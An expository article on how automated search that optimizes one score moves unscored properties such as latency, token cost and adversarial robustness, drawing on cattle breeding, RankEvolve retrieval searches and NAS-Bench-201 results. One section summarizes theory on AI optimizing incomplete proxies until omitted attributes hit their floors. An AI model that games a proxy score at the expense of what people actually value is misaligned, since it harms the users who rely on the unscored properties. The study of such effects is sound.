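# What happens to latency, fairness and robustness when automated search optimizes one score

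## How a search for one score moves everything else

In automated search, a program rather than an engineer tries many versions of a system and keeps the one that does best on a test. Machine-learning teams use it to set hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that must be fixed before training) and to choose the structure of a neural network, which is called neural architecture search. They also use it to assemble whole pipelines of data steps, model and settings, which is called automated machine learning, or AutoML. More recently, people have applied search to software. A language model rewrites a program, a test scores the new version, and the model tries again.

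Most of these methods use a single number to decide which version of a system is better, but people usually want more from the system than that number measures. A search engine has to answer quickly as well as correctly, a lending model should not make more mistakes about one group of applicants than about another, and an image classifier should still work when the photograph is blurred. Other fields have long studied what happens to properties that are left out of the selection score. Animal breeders have a formula for it, and a few lines of statistics give much of the answer.

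### The loop and its vocabulary

A candidate is one model, pipeline, program or ranking policy that the search tries and scores. The headline score is the single number the search uses to rank candidates and decide which to keep. A secondary objective is a property that people want in the result but that has little or no weight in the headline score.

The search proposes candidates, scores them and keeps the best, then usually starts again from what it kept. Random search, the simplest version, draws every candidate independently, so a whole run amounts to picking the best of one large batch. Evolutionary algorithms work in generations, as *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Karl, Pielok and colleagues, 2022) describes. The algorithm picks parents from among the better candidates, makes offspring by recombining two parents or changing one at random, and scores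 the offspring. It then discards candidates, mostly poor ones, until the population is back to its former size. When a language model evolves programs, the cycle is much the same, with the language model making the changes.

The search scores candidates and picks winners on selection data. The team then checks the winner on held-out data, which the search never sees. Karl and colleagues insist on keeping the two apart because a winner's score on selection data tends to be too high (some candidates win because of noise, as the section on hotel search discusses). But held-out data protect only against that error. A retrieval program can score just as well on new queries and still take twice as long to answer them, and the team won't notice unless it measures the time.

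Two headline scores for rankings will come up often. Recall@k is the share of relevant items that appear among the first k results. If four documents answer a query and three of them are in the first ten results, Recall@10 is 0.75. nDCG@k scores the order of the first k results from 0 to 1. It gives a relevant item at position *i* a credit of 1/log₂(*i* + 1), adds up the credits over the first k positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order. If only two documents are relevant, a ranking with them at positions 1 and 2 earns 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, the maximum, so its nDCG@3 is 1. With them at positions 2 and 3, the credits add up to 0.63 + 0.50 = 1.13, and nDCG@3 falls to 0.69. Recall@3 is 1 for both rankings, so a search that optimizes recall would score them equally.

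Suppose a search finds three retrieval programs. Program A has a recall of 0.80 and takes 40 milliseconds (ms) per query, B has 0.84 and takes 90 ms, and C has 0.79 and takes 60 ms. A has higher recall than C and is faster, so there is no reason to choose C. A and B make up the Pareto front, the set of candidates for which no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

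A weighted sum chooses between A and B by multiplying each objective by a fixed weight and adding the results. If a hundredth of recall is worth 10 ms, A wins by 76 points to 75; if it is worth 20 ms, B wins by 79.5 to 78. Someone therefore has to choose the weights before knowing which options are available, which Karl and colleagues count as a main drawback of the method. They also point out that a weighted sum can miss programs on the front. Suppose a program D has a recall of 0.81 at 70 ms. D belongs to the front because it is faster than B and has higher recall than A, but no choice of weights makes it the winner, because it lies in a dent in the front between them.

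There are other ways to account for secondary objectives. Constrained optimization maximizes the main score among candidates that meet set limits on other properties, such as 50 ms per query. Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate in each region of a grid of chosen properties, so a slow program with a higher score does not replace the best of the fast programs. Lexicographic order compares candidates on the most important objective first, and on the next only when they tie within a tolerance. In practice, according to Karl and colleagues, people often neglect the additional objectives altogether because they lack knowledge and convenient software.

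### The best of n candidates

Take the plainest search, with *n* independent candidates and one winner. Write *U* for a candidate's headline score and *V* for some side property, with means $\mu_U$ and $\mu_V$, standard deviations $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_V$, and correlation *r*. Assume that the two are jointly normal, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that a straight line describes the relation between them. Then every candidate satisfies

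$$V = \mu_V + r\,\frac{\sigma_V}{\sigma_U}\,(U - \mu_U) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the part of *V* that has nothing to do with *U*. It has mean zero and is independent of *U*. The search looks only at *U*, so picking the highest *U* reveals nothing about $\varepsilon$, whose expected value in the winner is still zero. What remains is

$$\mathrm{E}[V_{\text{winner}}] = \mu_V + r\,\sigma_V\,m(n),$$

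where *m(n)* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. Statisticians call the winner's *V* the concomitant of the largest *U*. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, credits the result to David and Galambos and puts it to quite a different use, finding large inner products quickly.

No simple formula gives *m(n)* exactly, but numerical integration can compute it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 1.54 for *n* = 10 and 2.51 for *n* = 100. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 ln ln *n* + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for 1,000 candidates.

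Let the side property be latency, the time a program takes to answer, with a mean of 100 ms and a standard deviation of 20 ms among the candidates. High latency is bad, so a positive *r* here means that better-scoring candidates tend to be slower. The winner's expected latency is then:

| Candidates tried | m(n) | r = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 115 ms | 100 ms | 85 ms |
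| 100 | 2.51 | 125 ms | 100 ms | 75 ms |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 132 ms | 100 ms | 68 ms |

At *n* = 100, the winner's latency shifts up or down by 0.5 × 20 × 2.51, or 25 ms. When higher-scoring candidates tend to be faster (the right-hand column), the search reduces latency without aiming to. When they tend to be slower, latency gets worse as the search grows, but at a slowing rate, because *m(n)* grows only about as fast as the square root of 2 log *n*. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds 7 ms, and a million candidates would put the winner at about 149 ms.

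The latency added per unit of score gained does not depend on the size of the search. The winner's score is *m(n)* standard deviations above average and its latency is *r* times *m(n)* standard deviations above average, so at *r* = 0.5 each standard deviation of score gained adds half a standard deviation of latency. Stopping early reduces the gain and the added latency in the same proportion.

A search can still return a slow program when *r* is zero. The expected latency stays at 100 ms, but the winner is in effect a random draw, and about one search in six will return a program slower than 120 ms. The table's other columns are averages too. Pham also gives the variance, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 ms for the winner's latency at *n* = 100 and *r* = 0.5. Roughly one search in twelve would therefore produce a winner faster than the average candidate, even though score and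 speed conflict. A team that ran only one search and got such a winner might conclude that there was no conflict.

A team can estimate the correlation in advance by measuring score and latency on fifty random candidates. The standard error of *r* is then about 0.14 when *r* is near zero, which makes the latency forecast for a search of 100 candidates uncertain by about 7 ms.

### The same algebra in cattle

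Breeders call this effect the correlated response to selection. In units of genetic standard deviation, they compute it as the intensity of selection times its accuracy times the genetic correlation between the two traits. *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* uses this form. Intensity plays the same role as *m(n)*. The formula includes accuracy because breeders want good genes but can measure them only imperfectly.

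Dairy cattle are the best-known case. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield per US Holstein cow rose 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 kg to 11,324 kg. The cows of 2004 also took about 30 days longer to conceive. Breeders had not intended this, and until 2003 the country had no genetic evaluation of fertility that could have shown the trend. Evidence from the University of Minnesota points to selection, rather than feed or housing, as the cause. The university had kept an unselected line of Holsteins since 1964 under the same management as a line it selected for milk, and the unselected cows changed in neither yield nor fertility.

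Researchers still disagree about how strong the genetic link is. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, estimate a genetic correlation of −0.38 between protein yield and conception in Israeli Holsteins. *Identification of loci associated with conception rate in primiparous Holstein cows* reports small correlations between milk yield and conception, with zero inside their margins of error. Differences in herd management may explain part of the disagreement. The dispute is about the size of *r* in a given population and doesn't affect the Minnesota comparison, where both lines were managed the same way.

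Israel added conception to its national breeding index in 2000. By 2018, the average breeding value for conception had risen by 2.9%, according to Weller and colleagues, while the genetic correlation between conception and protein yield had barely changed. A secondary objective can therefore improve despite an unfavorable correlation if it has some weight in the score.

### Where the formula stops

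The *r* in the formula describes all the candidates, but the winner comes from the extreme top, where the relation may differ. In 1960 the geneticist Douglas Falconer gave a reason to expect it to get worse, in a remark that Weller and colleagues set out to test. When breeders select for two traits at once, the gene variants that help both spread first. Once the whole population has these, most of the remaining variation comes from variants that help one trait and harm the other. Similarly, in software, removing a wasteful step may make a program both faster and better, but a programmer can remove it only once.

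The evidence from breeding is mixed. *SNP-based selection strategies reveal antagonistic and favorable genetic architectures* reports a simulation in which the correlation between milk and fertility fell from about 0.65 to 0.34 over 50 generations, even though every gene variant in that scenario was good for both traits. The Israeli herd showed no such decline over three decades of real selection. But three decades is only a few cattle generations, and an automated search can run through more generations than that in an afternoon.

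Of any two programs on the Pareto front of recall and speed, the one with higher recall must be slower. Otherwise it would beat the other on both measures, and the other would not be on the front. A search whose candidates have reached the limit of what is possible therefore faces a trade-off between score and speed, even if the two were positively correlated among the thousands of mediocre candidates it tried earlier.

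Another limit of the formula is that it assumes the search picks from a fixed pool. Most of the searches in the following sections make new candidates from old winners, so side effects accumulate. In RankEvolve, for example, a language model rewrites retrieval programs. Suppose that each round's 100 variants scatter around the previous winner with the same spread and the same correlation of 0.5 as before. After ten rounds, expected latency is up by 250 ms, compared with 32 ms for the best of 1,000 candidates in a single batch. The headline score gains in the same proportion, which is why people search this way. Real searches run out of easy variation long before that, so the 250 ms figure is a rough upper estimate rather than a forecast. Still, the decline in Holstein fertility was close to a straight line over forty years, which fits steady accumulation better than the slow growth of *m(n)*.

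### When a search can trade one property for another

A search that builds candidates, unlike one that only picks among existing ones, can take resources away from an unscored property and put them into a scored one. For example, it may build a program that averages ten rankings, which improves recall but makes the program slower. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes this kind of exchange in general terms, for a person who gives a machine an incomplete goal.

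In their model, a state of the world has *L* attributes that people value, and more of each is better. All the attributes draw on a common budget. A state *s* is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where *C* is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute *i* also has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot go. The machine receives a score that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*, and is continuous and strictly increasing in each of those. It then changes the state bit by bit to raise the score as high as the budget allows. Theorem 1 states that if this process converges to some state $s^*$, every attribute *k* missing from the score is at its floor there, so $s^*_k = b_k$.

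To prove this, suppose that some unscored attribute *k* were still above its floor at $s^*$. Because *C* increases strictly in every attribute, lowering *k* slightly would free some of the budget, leaving room to raise some scored attribute *j* slightly. The new state is possible and has a higher score, so $s^*$ was not the highest-scoring state. This contradicts the assumption that the process had finished there.

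This argument requires only that the attributes draw on the same budget, not that they be correlated. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, though, that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". An attribute can fall to its minimum without much harm if that minimum is tolerable.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of all four, but the score covers only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, and for simplicity no attribute can fall below zero. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. As the search shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the total rises to 20, when all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when diversity and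 well-being reach zero, while the score rises throughout, from 2 to 14.1. Anyone who checked only the score and the total when the total peaked would have reported a success, although diversity and well-being had already dropped from 7 to 5.

Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimization is certain to end badly. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the lowest possible value of some unscored attribute must be low enough. When both conditions hold, optimization drives total value below any chosen level.

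Real searches break these assumptions in several ways, mostly to the benefit of the secondary objectives. A search stops when the money runs out, which may happen on the rising part of the path. Many programs are slow because they are badly written, in which case the budget is not yet binding and one edit can improve both speed and recall. The proof also assumes that exchanges can be made in small amounts and that the search can find them, but programs come in discrete versions and the available edits may not include the useful exchange. Headline scores also plateau. Recall cannot exceed 1, and where further edits leave it unchanged, there is no more pressure on latency, which then drifts as it does at *r* = 0.

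Whoever builds the test often sets the floor, so the floor deserves more attention than it usually gets. If the test rejects any program that runs longer than ten seconds, ten seconds is the floor for speed, and by Theorem 1 a thorough search will end up there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The first is for the machine to hold every unscored attribute constant, if it can. A suitable score then rises only when total value does, but someone has to know what all those attributes are. The second is for the person to revise the score as the work proceeds, always including the attributes that currently matter most per unit of budget. They prove that this helps over short distances, provided that the machine wastes nothing.

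All this concerns scores that leave something out. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), which discusses when maximizing a stand-in for one's real goals does harm, the philosopher Sven Neth objected that the model covers too few kinds of imperfect score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) takes up the objection. In its version, the score increases strictly in every attribute that people value, and its only fault is to trade them off at the wrong rates. Theorem 6.1 states that, if the set of possible states is bounded, there is such a score whose optimization leaves people with a value of at most η if and only if some point on the Pareto front is worth at most η to them.

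A complete score guarantees an outcome on the Pareto front, unlike an incomplete one, but that outcome may be the worst on the front. Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant run by a machine whose score rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some scores of this kind are highest when the kitchen makes as many meals as it can and satisfaction is zero. For the outcome to be the worst of all possible states, the set of possibilities must include a point that is neither better all round nor worse all round than any other. Cross and colleagues call sets with this shape possible but not very natural.

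The two theorems also differ in strength. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, optimizing any score that omits an attribute drives that attribute to its minimum if the process converges. Cross and colleagues prove only that a bad complete score exists, and they say they have no estimate of how likely one is to arise. Their result is a reason to choose the weights carefully in a weighted sum of recall and latency, but it gives little reason to leave latency out.

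One suggestion is to optimize less hard, for instance with a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few percent of options instead of taking the best. In the normal model, this has no special advantage. A random pick from the top tenth of a large pool scores, on average, about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. At *r* = 0.5, its latency rises by 18 ms, compared with 25 ms for the best of 100, but its score gain is smaller in the same proportion. A quantilizer helps only where the highest-scoring options are worse than the straight line predicts.

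## A retrieval program evolved for recall, and its speed

*RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite a text-retrieval program hundreds of times and kept the versions that found more of the relevant documents. The search measured speed at every step but gave it no weight. The final program finds more relevant documents but takes eleven times as long to answer a query.

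They started from BM25, a formula that search engines have used for more than thirty years. It scores a document *d* for a query *q* by adding up one contribution for each query word *t*:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\mathrm{avgdl}}\right)}$$

Here tf(*t*, *d*) is the number of times the word *t* occurs in the document *d*, |*d*| is the document's length and avgdl is the average document length. IDF(*t*) is large for words that few documents contain. In the fraction, each further occurrence of a word adds less than the one before. With the settings in RankEvolve ($k_1$ = 0.9, *b* = 0.4) and a document of average length, one occurrence counts 1, two count 1.31 and ten count 1.74. A program can calculate each word's contribution without looking at the other words, which helps make BM25 fast.

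### Three hundred rewrites

The starting program is about 300 lines of Python. The language model, GPT-5.2, could rewrite how the program represents documents and queries and how it scores one against the other. At each step the model received a parent program and several others for reference, each with its test results, and proposed an edit. An evaluator then ran the edited program on 12 datasets and computed the headline score, 0.8 times the average Recall@100 plus 0.2 times the average nDCG@10, both in percentage points. Recall has the larger weight because BM25 usually serves as a first stage, and the slower model that reorders its results cannot recover a document that the first stage missed.

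The main run took 300 steps and produced its best program at step 293. Nian and colleagues then tested that program on 16 datasets that the search had never used. They also ran 200-step searches from two restricted versions of the same BM25 program. The "constrained" version let the model change settings and choose among ready-made variants of the formula's parts. The "composable" version let it rewrite those parts but kept the order of processing fixed. The "freeform" version is unrestricted, and the table gives its best program after 200 and 300 steps. Query times are averages over all 28 datasets.

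| Program | Score, 12 selection datasets | Score, 16 held-out datasets | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BM25 | 40.30 | 49.77 | 56.72 ms |
| Constrained | 42.87 | 50.47 | 58.50 ms |
| Composable | 43.31 | 51.33 | 111.49 ms |
| Freeform, step 177 | 44.35 | 51.20 | 171.52 ms |
| Freeform, step 293 | 44.58 | 52.22 | 648.89 ms |

On the selection data, the first 177 freeform steps raised the score by 4.05 points and added 115 ms to each query. The next 116 steps raised it by 0.23 points and added 477 ms. The added latency per point was therefore about 28 ms in the first stretch and about 2,100 ms in the second.

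The late steps look better on held-out data, where they gained 1.02 points, compared with 1.43 for the first 177 steps. Each point gained there came with 80 ms of added latency in the early steps and 468 ms in the late ones. Recall and nDCG both rose between steps 177 and 293 on each of the three benchmark collections that supply the held-out datasets. Stopping the search at step 177 because the selection score had flattened would have missed a real improvement. But this is one run, and another might not repeat the late gain.

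The straight-line model of the previous section predicts that each point gained adds the same latency. Here the latency added per point rises, which is closer to Falconer's expectation for cattle, where the changes that help without doing harm run out first. Nian and colleagues similarly suggest that early mutations tend to make structural changes with large gains, while later ones add refinements that work but are slow.

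### Where the time probably went

Nian and colleagues publish the formula of the final program but no breakdown of its running time, so any explanation of the slowdown is an inference. The most likely cause is that the program does BM25-style scoring four times, on whole words, the first five letters of each word, pairs of neighboring words, and every run of three characters. It then adds the four scores, giving the last three weights of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12. A three-character fragment occurs in far more documents than a whole word does, so scoring fragments probably gives the program many more matches to process. A further factor reduces the influence of the fragment score for queries made of common words, but it never reaches zero, so the work is the same unless the code skips fragments when the factor is small.

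Within each space the program computes

$$\ln(1+E)\times\frac{c\,s\,m\,r}{\ell},$$

where *E* is the evidence from the matching words, much as in BM25. The other letters stand for factors close to 1. They reward a document for covering more of the query's weight (*c*), for using the query's words more often than the collection at large does (*s*), for matching a larger number of them (*m*) and for containing a very rare one (*r*), and they penalize length ($\ell$). Several of these depend on which query words a document matches taken together, so the program can no longer treat the words one by one.

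A second search suggests that the token spaces affect query time more than the multipliers do. Nian and colleagues also evolved query likelihood, another classical formula, for 200 steps. The evolved version adds many scoring terms, including a penalty for missing words, a bonus for coverage and an adjustment for length, but it works in a single token space. Its query time rose from 178 ms to 325 ms, a factor of 1.8.

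### Visible figures that no one scored

The evaluator measured every program's latency, and the language model could see the figures, but the model's instructions didn't mention speed. The headline score alone decided which programs stayed in the store and which ones the search favored as parents, so a slow edit would have beaten a fast one whenever it scored a hundredth of a point higher.

*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (Lin, Nian and Fang, 2026) provides a second case, with programs that retrieve documents using BM25 and then ask a language model to rank them. The cost of a query depends mainly on how many tokens (pieces of text) that model reads and writes. The paper compares an existing search method, AdaEvolve, with a version that also shows the model that rewrites the programs how each recent edit changed every metric, including tokens per query. Both searches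 selected programs on nDCG@10 alone. The programs from the better-informed search used 71,800 tokens per query on average over 12 datasets, compared with 53,700 for AdaEvolve's. They also ranked documents better, with an nDCG@10 of 0.346 against 0.323. Because the extra information included more than token counts, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing them, but showing them didn't keep token use down.

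In the search on biology questions, one edit made the model read the candidates in more heavily overlapping batches. This raised nDCG on the selection data from 0.380 to 0.390 and tokens per query from 34,707 to 60,074, and the search recorded the result as its best program so far. A later edit produced a program that scored 0.391 with 8,822 tokens per query. It scored higher than the program the search started from and used about a quarter of the tokens, but the search counted it as a failure because the leading program by then scored 0.607.

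### What a weight of 0.2 protects

RankEvolve scores each program by a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on recall and 0.2 on nDCG. A program that loses 3 points of nDCG therefore still scores higher overall if it gains more than 0.75 points of recall. The search made such trades. Nian and colleagues report that nDCG dipped at exactly the steps where recall made its largest jumps.

The search did little lasting damage to nDCG@10. On the held-out part of BEIR, one of the benchmark collections, nDCG@10 fell from 48.16 for the original program to 46.87 at step 177, then recovered to 47.90. Over all 16 held-out datasets, the published averages imply that nDCG@10 went from 35.8 to 35.4 and then to 36.4, while recall rose from 53.3 to 56.2. About 95% of the gain in the held-out score came from recall.

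nDCG probably held up so well because it is related to recall. A formula that is better at identifying relevant documents tends both to find more of them and to rank them higher. The weight on nDCG alone would have allowed a large loss. One point of recall counted as much as four points of nDCG, so the 2.9-point gain in recall could have offset an nDCG loss of more than 11 points. A small weight penalizes harm to a property, but the amount of harm depends on how many trade-offs the search finds that still raise the overall score. Latency had a weight of zero, so the score included no penalty for slower programs.

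### Diversity in the wrong dimensions

RankEvolve already stored its programs in quality-diversity grids, one 12-by-12 grid for each of its three separate populations. One axis was code length and the other was how much a program's text differed from the rest. Nian and colleagues chose this arrangement to keep the search from getting stuck on one design.

Neither axis measures speed. Code length doesn't reliably indicate it, because a short loop over every document can take longer to run than pages of special cases. A slow program could therefore displace a fast one of similar length and novelty by scoring slightly higher. The grids had 432 cells in total for about 300 programs, so some fast programs may well have survived to the end. The winner was slow because Nian and colleagues took the program with the highest score from the whole store. If query time had been an axis, the store would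 also have held the best program found in each range of speed, as in the architecture searches described in a later section.

### Limiting what the search may edit

The constrained search added less than 2 ms to a query. Its edits could adjust the formula but could not add another pass over the documents, so the program could not become much slower. On held-out data it gained 0.70 points, 29% of what the freeform search gained in 300 steps. The composable search gained 1.56 points, or 64% of the freeform gain, and added 55 ms, compared with 592 ms for the freeform search. This was only one run, and the composable search's rules did not prevent slow formulas, so another run could produce a slower program.

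Nian and colleagues conclude that more freedom gives higher scores on both seen and unseen data. This holds for seen data, but on the held-out datasets the composable program scores 51.33 and the best freeform program after the same 200 steps scores 51.20. The composable program is also faster. The freeform search scored higher there only after another 100 steps, which the composable search did not get. Restriction limited the gain in the constrained case, but the evidence that it did so in the composable case is weaker than their summary suggests.

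In an experiment at Vespa, a search-engine company, a restricted agent gained more on new data than one with more freedom. *Re-autoresearching MSMARCO BM25, on Vespa*, by Eriksen and Thoresen, revisits an earlier trial in which Doug Turnbull let an agent write arbitrary Python to improve BM25. Eriksen and Thoresen's agent could only combine ranking features that Vespa already offered. Both agents tuned on a sample of 650,000 passages and were tested on the full collection of 8.84 million. The measure was MRR@10, the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first relevant result, or zero if the top ten contain none. The Python agent gained 0.044 on the sample but only 0.009 on the full collection. The restricted agent gained 0.015 on both and scored higher on the full collection, at 0.2053 against 0.1991. The Python agent's code included word lists that fitted the sample and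 little else.

The two agents also tested changes differently. Turnbull's agent used a single split of the queries, while each change by the Vespa agent had to pass tests on ten random subsets. That stricter test may explain some of the difference in results. Vespa also has a commercial interest in showing that its ready-made features are enough.

In a separate, human-guided search, Eriksen and Thoresen improved both quality and speed with one change: they had the engine ignore query words that occur in more than 5% of documents. MRR@10 on the sample rose by 0.014, and query time fell by more than half because common words have the longest lists of matching documents. RankEvolve's formula also plays down common words, but this probably saved no time because the program apparently still looks them up. It only shrinks their weight, to about 0.29 for a word with an IDF of 1 compared with 6.4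 for one with an IDF of 8. The search's score was made of recall and nDCG, so it did not reward skipping a word over giving it almost no weight.

### Searches with speed in the score

The RankEvolve paper describes adding latency to the objective as "a straightforward extension" and leaves it for later. The first author's next search of this kind, in *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (Nian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), left latency out and selected on Recall@100 alone. Its only time limit was that each candidate program had to finish building its index within two hours.

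Lin and colleagues did put cost in the score, in a second set of searches. They count tokens instead of seconds because the time a program takes depends on what else the machine is doing, so the same program would score differently at different moments. Tokens are an imperfect substitute, since many short calls made one after another can take longer than a few long ones. Their score is

$$s = 1+\min(a,b)+0.05\,(a+b),$$

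where *a* is the gain in nDCG over the starting program, as a share of the largest possible gain, and *b* is the share of the starting program's tokens that the new one saves. They limit both to the range from −1 to 1. The starting program scores exactly 1.

Because of the minimum, improving the lower of the two raises the score 21 times as much as improving the other (1.05 against 0.05). High quality can't make up for very high token use, whereas it could in a weighted sum that heavily favored quality. On the biology questions, the programs selected for quality alone used about 182,000 tokens per query, roughly five times as many as the starting program. Under the new score, they would get about 0, well below the starting program.

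With this score, average token use in the better-informed search fell from 71,800 to 12,676, and nDCG@10 fell from 0.346 to 0.305. The starting program's nDCG@10 was 0.257, so the new programs kept 54% of the gain with 18% of the tokens. For AdaEvolve, token use fell from 53,700 to 14,243 and nDCG@10 from 0.323 to 0.296, which kept 59% of the gain with 27% of the tokens. Much of the extra token use had therefore improved retrieval, but inefficiently.

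Outside text retrieval, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, treated measured latency as a second objective and had their search extend the Pareto front. In one task, the search wrote an equalizer, the part of a radio receiver that undoes distortion in the signal. The search reached its lowest error by generation 9 of 60 and made programs faster over the remaining generations, whereas RankEvolve's late steps made its programs slower. From the front, Aït Aoudia and colleagues chose a program that takes 2.17 ms and makes fewer errors than the strongest existing method, which takes 7.76 ms. The chosen program's error measure was 11% higher than that of the most accurate program found, which took 5.28 ms.

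A search can also optimize speed and set a minimum for quality. Esmat, Lacewell and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided ANN Index Optimization for Human-Object Interaction Retrieval*, had a language model tune the settings of an image-search system. Each configuration's score was the number of queries it answered per second if its mean average precision (mAP), a measure of ranking quality, was at least 0.15, and zero otherwise. The untuned system answered 8 queries per second with an mAP of 0.208, while the winning configuration answered about 300. Because mAP above 0.15 did not raise the score, a configuration could lose more than a quarter of the untuned system's mAP without penalty if that made it faster.

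## Neural networks searched for clean accuracy, and their robustness

RankEvolve's evaluator could time every program on the queries it was already using. Robustness is harder to measure during a search because it concerns inputs outside the selection data. Architecture searches for image classifiers usually use clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a network labels correctly, as their main score. A network can do very well on those images and still fail on others that a person would find just as easy.

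Such failures have three causes. In an adversarial attack, someone alters an image by amounts too small to notice to make the network err. A corruption is damage to the image that isn't meant to fool the network, such as blur, fog or compression. In a natural distribution shift, the images are intact but come from a different population than the training images, for instance from a hospital that stains its tissue slides differently.

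Attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel's value by at most ε, stated in steps of 1/255, the smallest change in an ordinary digital image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by ε in a single step, each in the direction that increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the directions each time, and brings any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to the limit. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Square Attack searches at random for changes that reduce the network's confidence in the right answer, without using the network's internals.

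### A search space measured in full

NAS-Bench-201 is a collection of small networks built for comparing search methods. Each network repeats one building block with six connections, and each connection carries one of five operations: a large or a small convolution (a filter that slides over the image), averaging, plain copying, or nothing. That makes 5⁶ = 15,625 blocks, of which 6,466 are truly different. The benchmark's makers trained all of them the same way on three image sets. For *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) ran the four attacks on every trained network at several values of ε. They also tested the networks for two of the image sets on 15 corruptions at five levels of severity.

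Because every result is already on file, anyone can simulate a search by looking up the results, repeat it a hundred times and compare its winner with the true best. Jung and colleagues did this with random search, an evolutionary algorithm, local search (which changes one operation at a time) and BANANAS (which predicts which candidates are worth trying), allowing each method 300 candidates. Each method optimized clean accuracy in one set of runs and accuracy under FGSM at ε = 1/255 in another. The table shows the winners' accuracy in percent, averaged over 100 runs, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. All four attacks use ε = 1/255.

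| Score and method | Clean | FGSM | PGD | APGD | Square | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network for each column | 94.68 | 69.24 | 58.85 | 54.02 | 73.61 | 58.55 |
| Clean: BANANAS | 94.21 | 64.25 | 41.10 | 18.62 | 68.69 | 55.52 |
| Clean: random search | 94.22 | 63.38 | 40.09 | 17.84 | 68.40 | 55.60 |
| Clean: evolution | 94.53 | 63.30 | 40.23 | 18.11 | 68.92 | 56.21 |
| Clean: local search | 94.65 | 63.95 | 41.17 | 18.74 | 69.59 | 56.90 |
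| FGSM: BANANAS | 93.52 | 66.35 | 45.59 | 20.72 | 68.01 | 54.88 |
| FGSM: random search | 93.57 | 67.25 | 46.15 | 20.93 | 68.44 | 55.10 |
| FGSM: evolution | 93.77 | 68.82 | 47.99 | 22.59 | 69.20 | 56.11 |
| FGSM: local search | 93.86 | 69.10 | 48.27 | 23.18 | 69.47 | 56.57 |

Local search on clean accuracy finds a network within 0.03 points of the best possible clean score. Compared with the best network on each robustness test, that network scores 1.7 points lower on corrupted images, 5 points lower under the FGSM attack, 18 lower under PGD and 35 lower under APGD. Some of this gap may not be worth closing, since the network most resistant to APGD could classify clean images poorly.

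When local search uses FGSM accuracy as its score instead, clean accuracy falls by 0.8 points. The network it selects closes 97% of the gap under FGSM, 40% under PGD and 13% under APGD. Robustness improves consistently only against these three attacks, which follow the network's gradients, although Jung and colleagues write that it improves against all the attacks. Under Square Attack, two search methods gain and two lose, all by less than 0.7 points. Accuracy on corrupted images falls slightly for all four methods.

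Across the four clean searches, from BANANAS to local search, clean accuracy rises from 94.21 to 94.65, and accuracy on corruptions rises at every step, from 55.52 to 56.90. Accuracy under APGD falls and then recovers, at 18.62, 17.84, 18.11 and 18.74. This suggests that corruption robustness rises with clean accuracy while adversarial robustness shows no consistent trend, though four searches are few, even if each result is an average of 100 runs.

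Changing any single operation in the network with the highest clean accuracy lowers both its clean accuracy and its accuracy on corrupted inputs. Some of these changes, however, increase adversarial robustness, which is the trade-off expected on a Pareto front. The network with the highest accuracy on corrupted inputs is two operation changes away from the one with the highest clean accuracy.

Adversarial robustness varies widely between architectures, which gives a search room to improve it. Among 408 networks with the same number of parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), average accuracy over all attacks ranges from 21% to 40%, so the arrangement of the connections alone can nearly double it. This advantage may not carry over to a different task, however. Networks that do well under the FGSM attack on one of the three image sets tend to do well on the others, but under the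 other attacks, Jung and colleagues found correlations between image sets that were close to zero or even negative.

### Searched and hand-designed networks

An earlier study compared networks from well-known searches with networks that people had designed. Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, trained all of them in the ordinary way and attacked them with ε = 8/255, eight times the limit in the table above. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, in percent:

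| Network | Origin | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | designed | 93.48 | 52.43 | 24.27 |
| DenseNet-169 | designed | 94.74 | 53.53 | 26.21 |
| NSGA-Net | searched | 96.94 | 66.08 | 11.10 |
| DARTS | searched | 97.03 | 58.53 | 7.09 |
| ProxylessNAS | searched | 97.92 | 51.73 | 3.22 |

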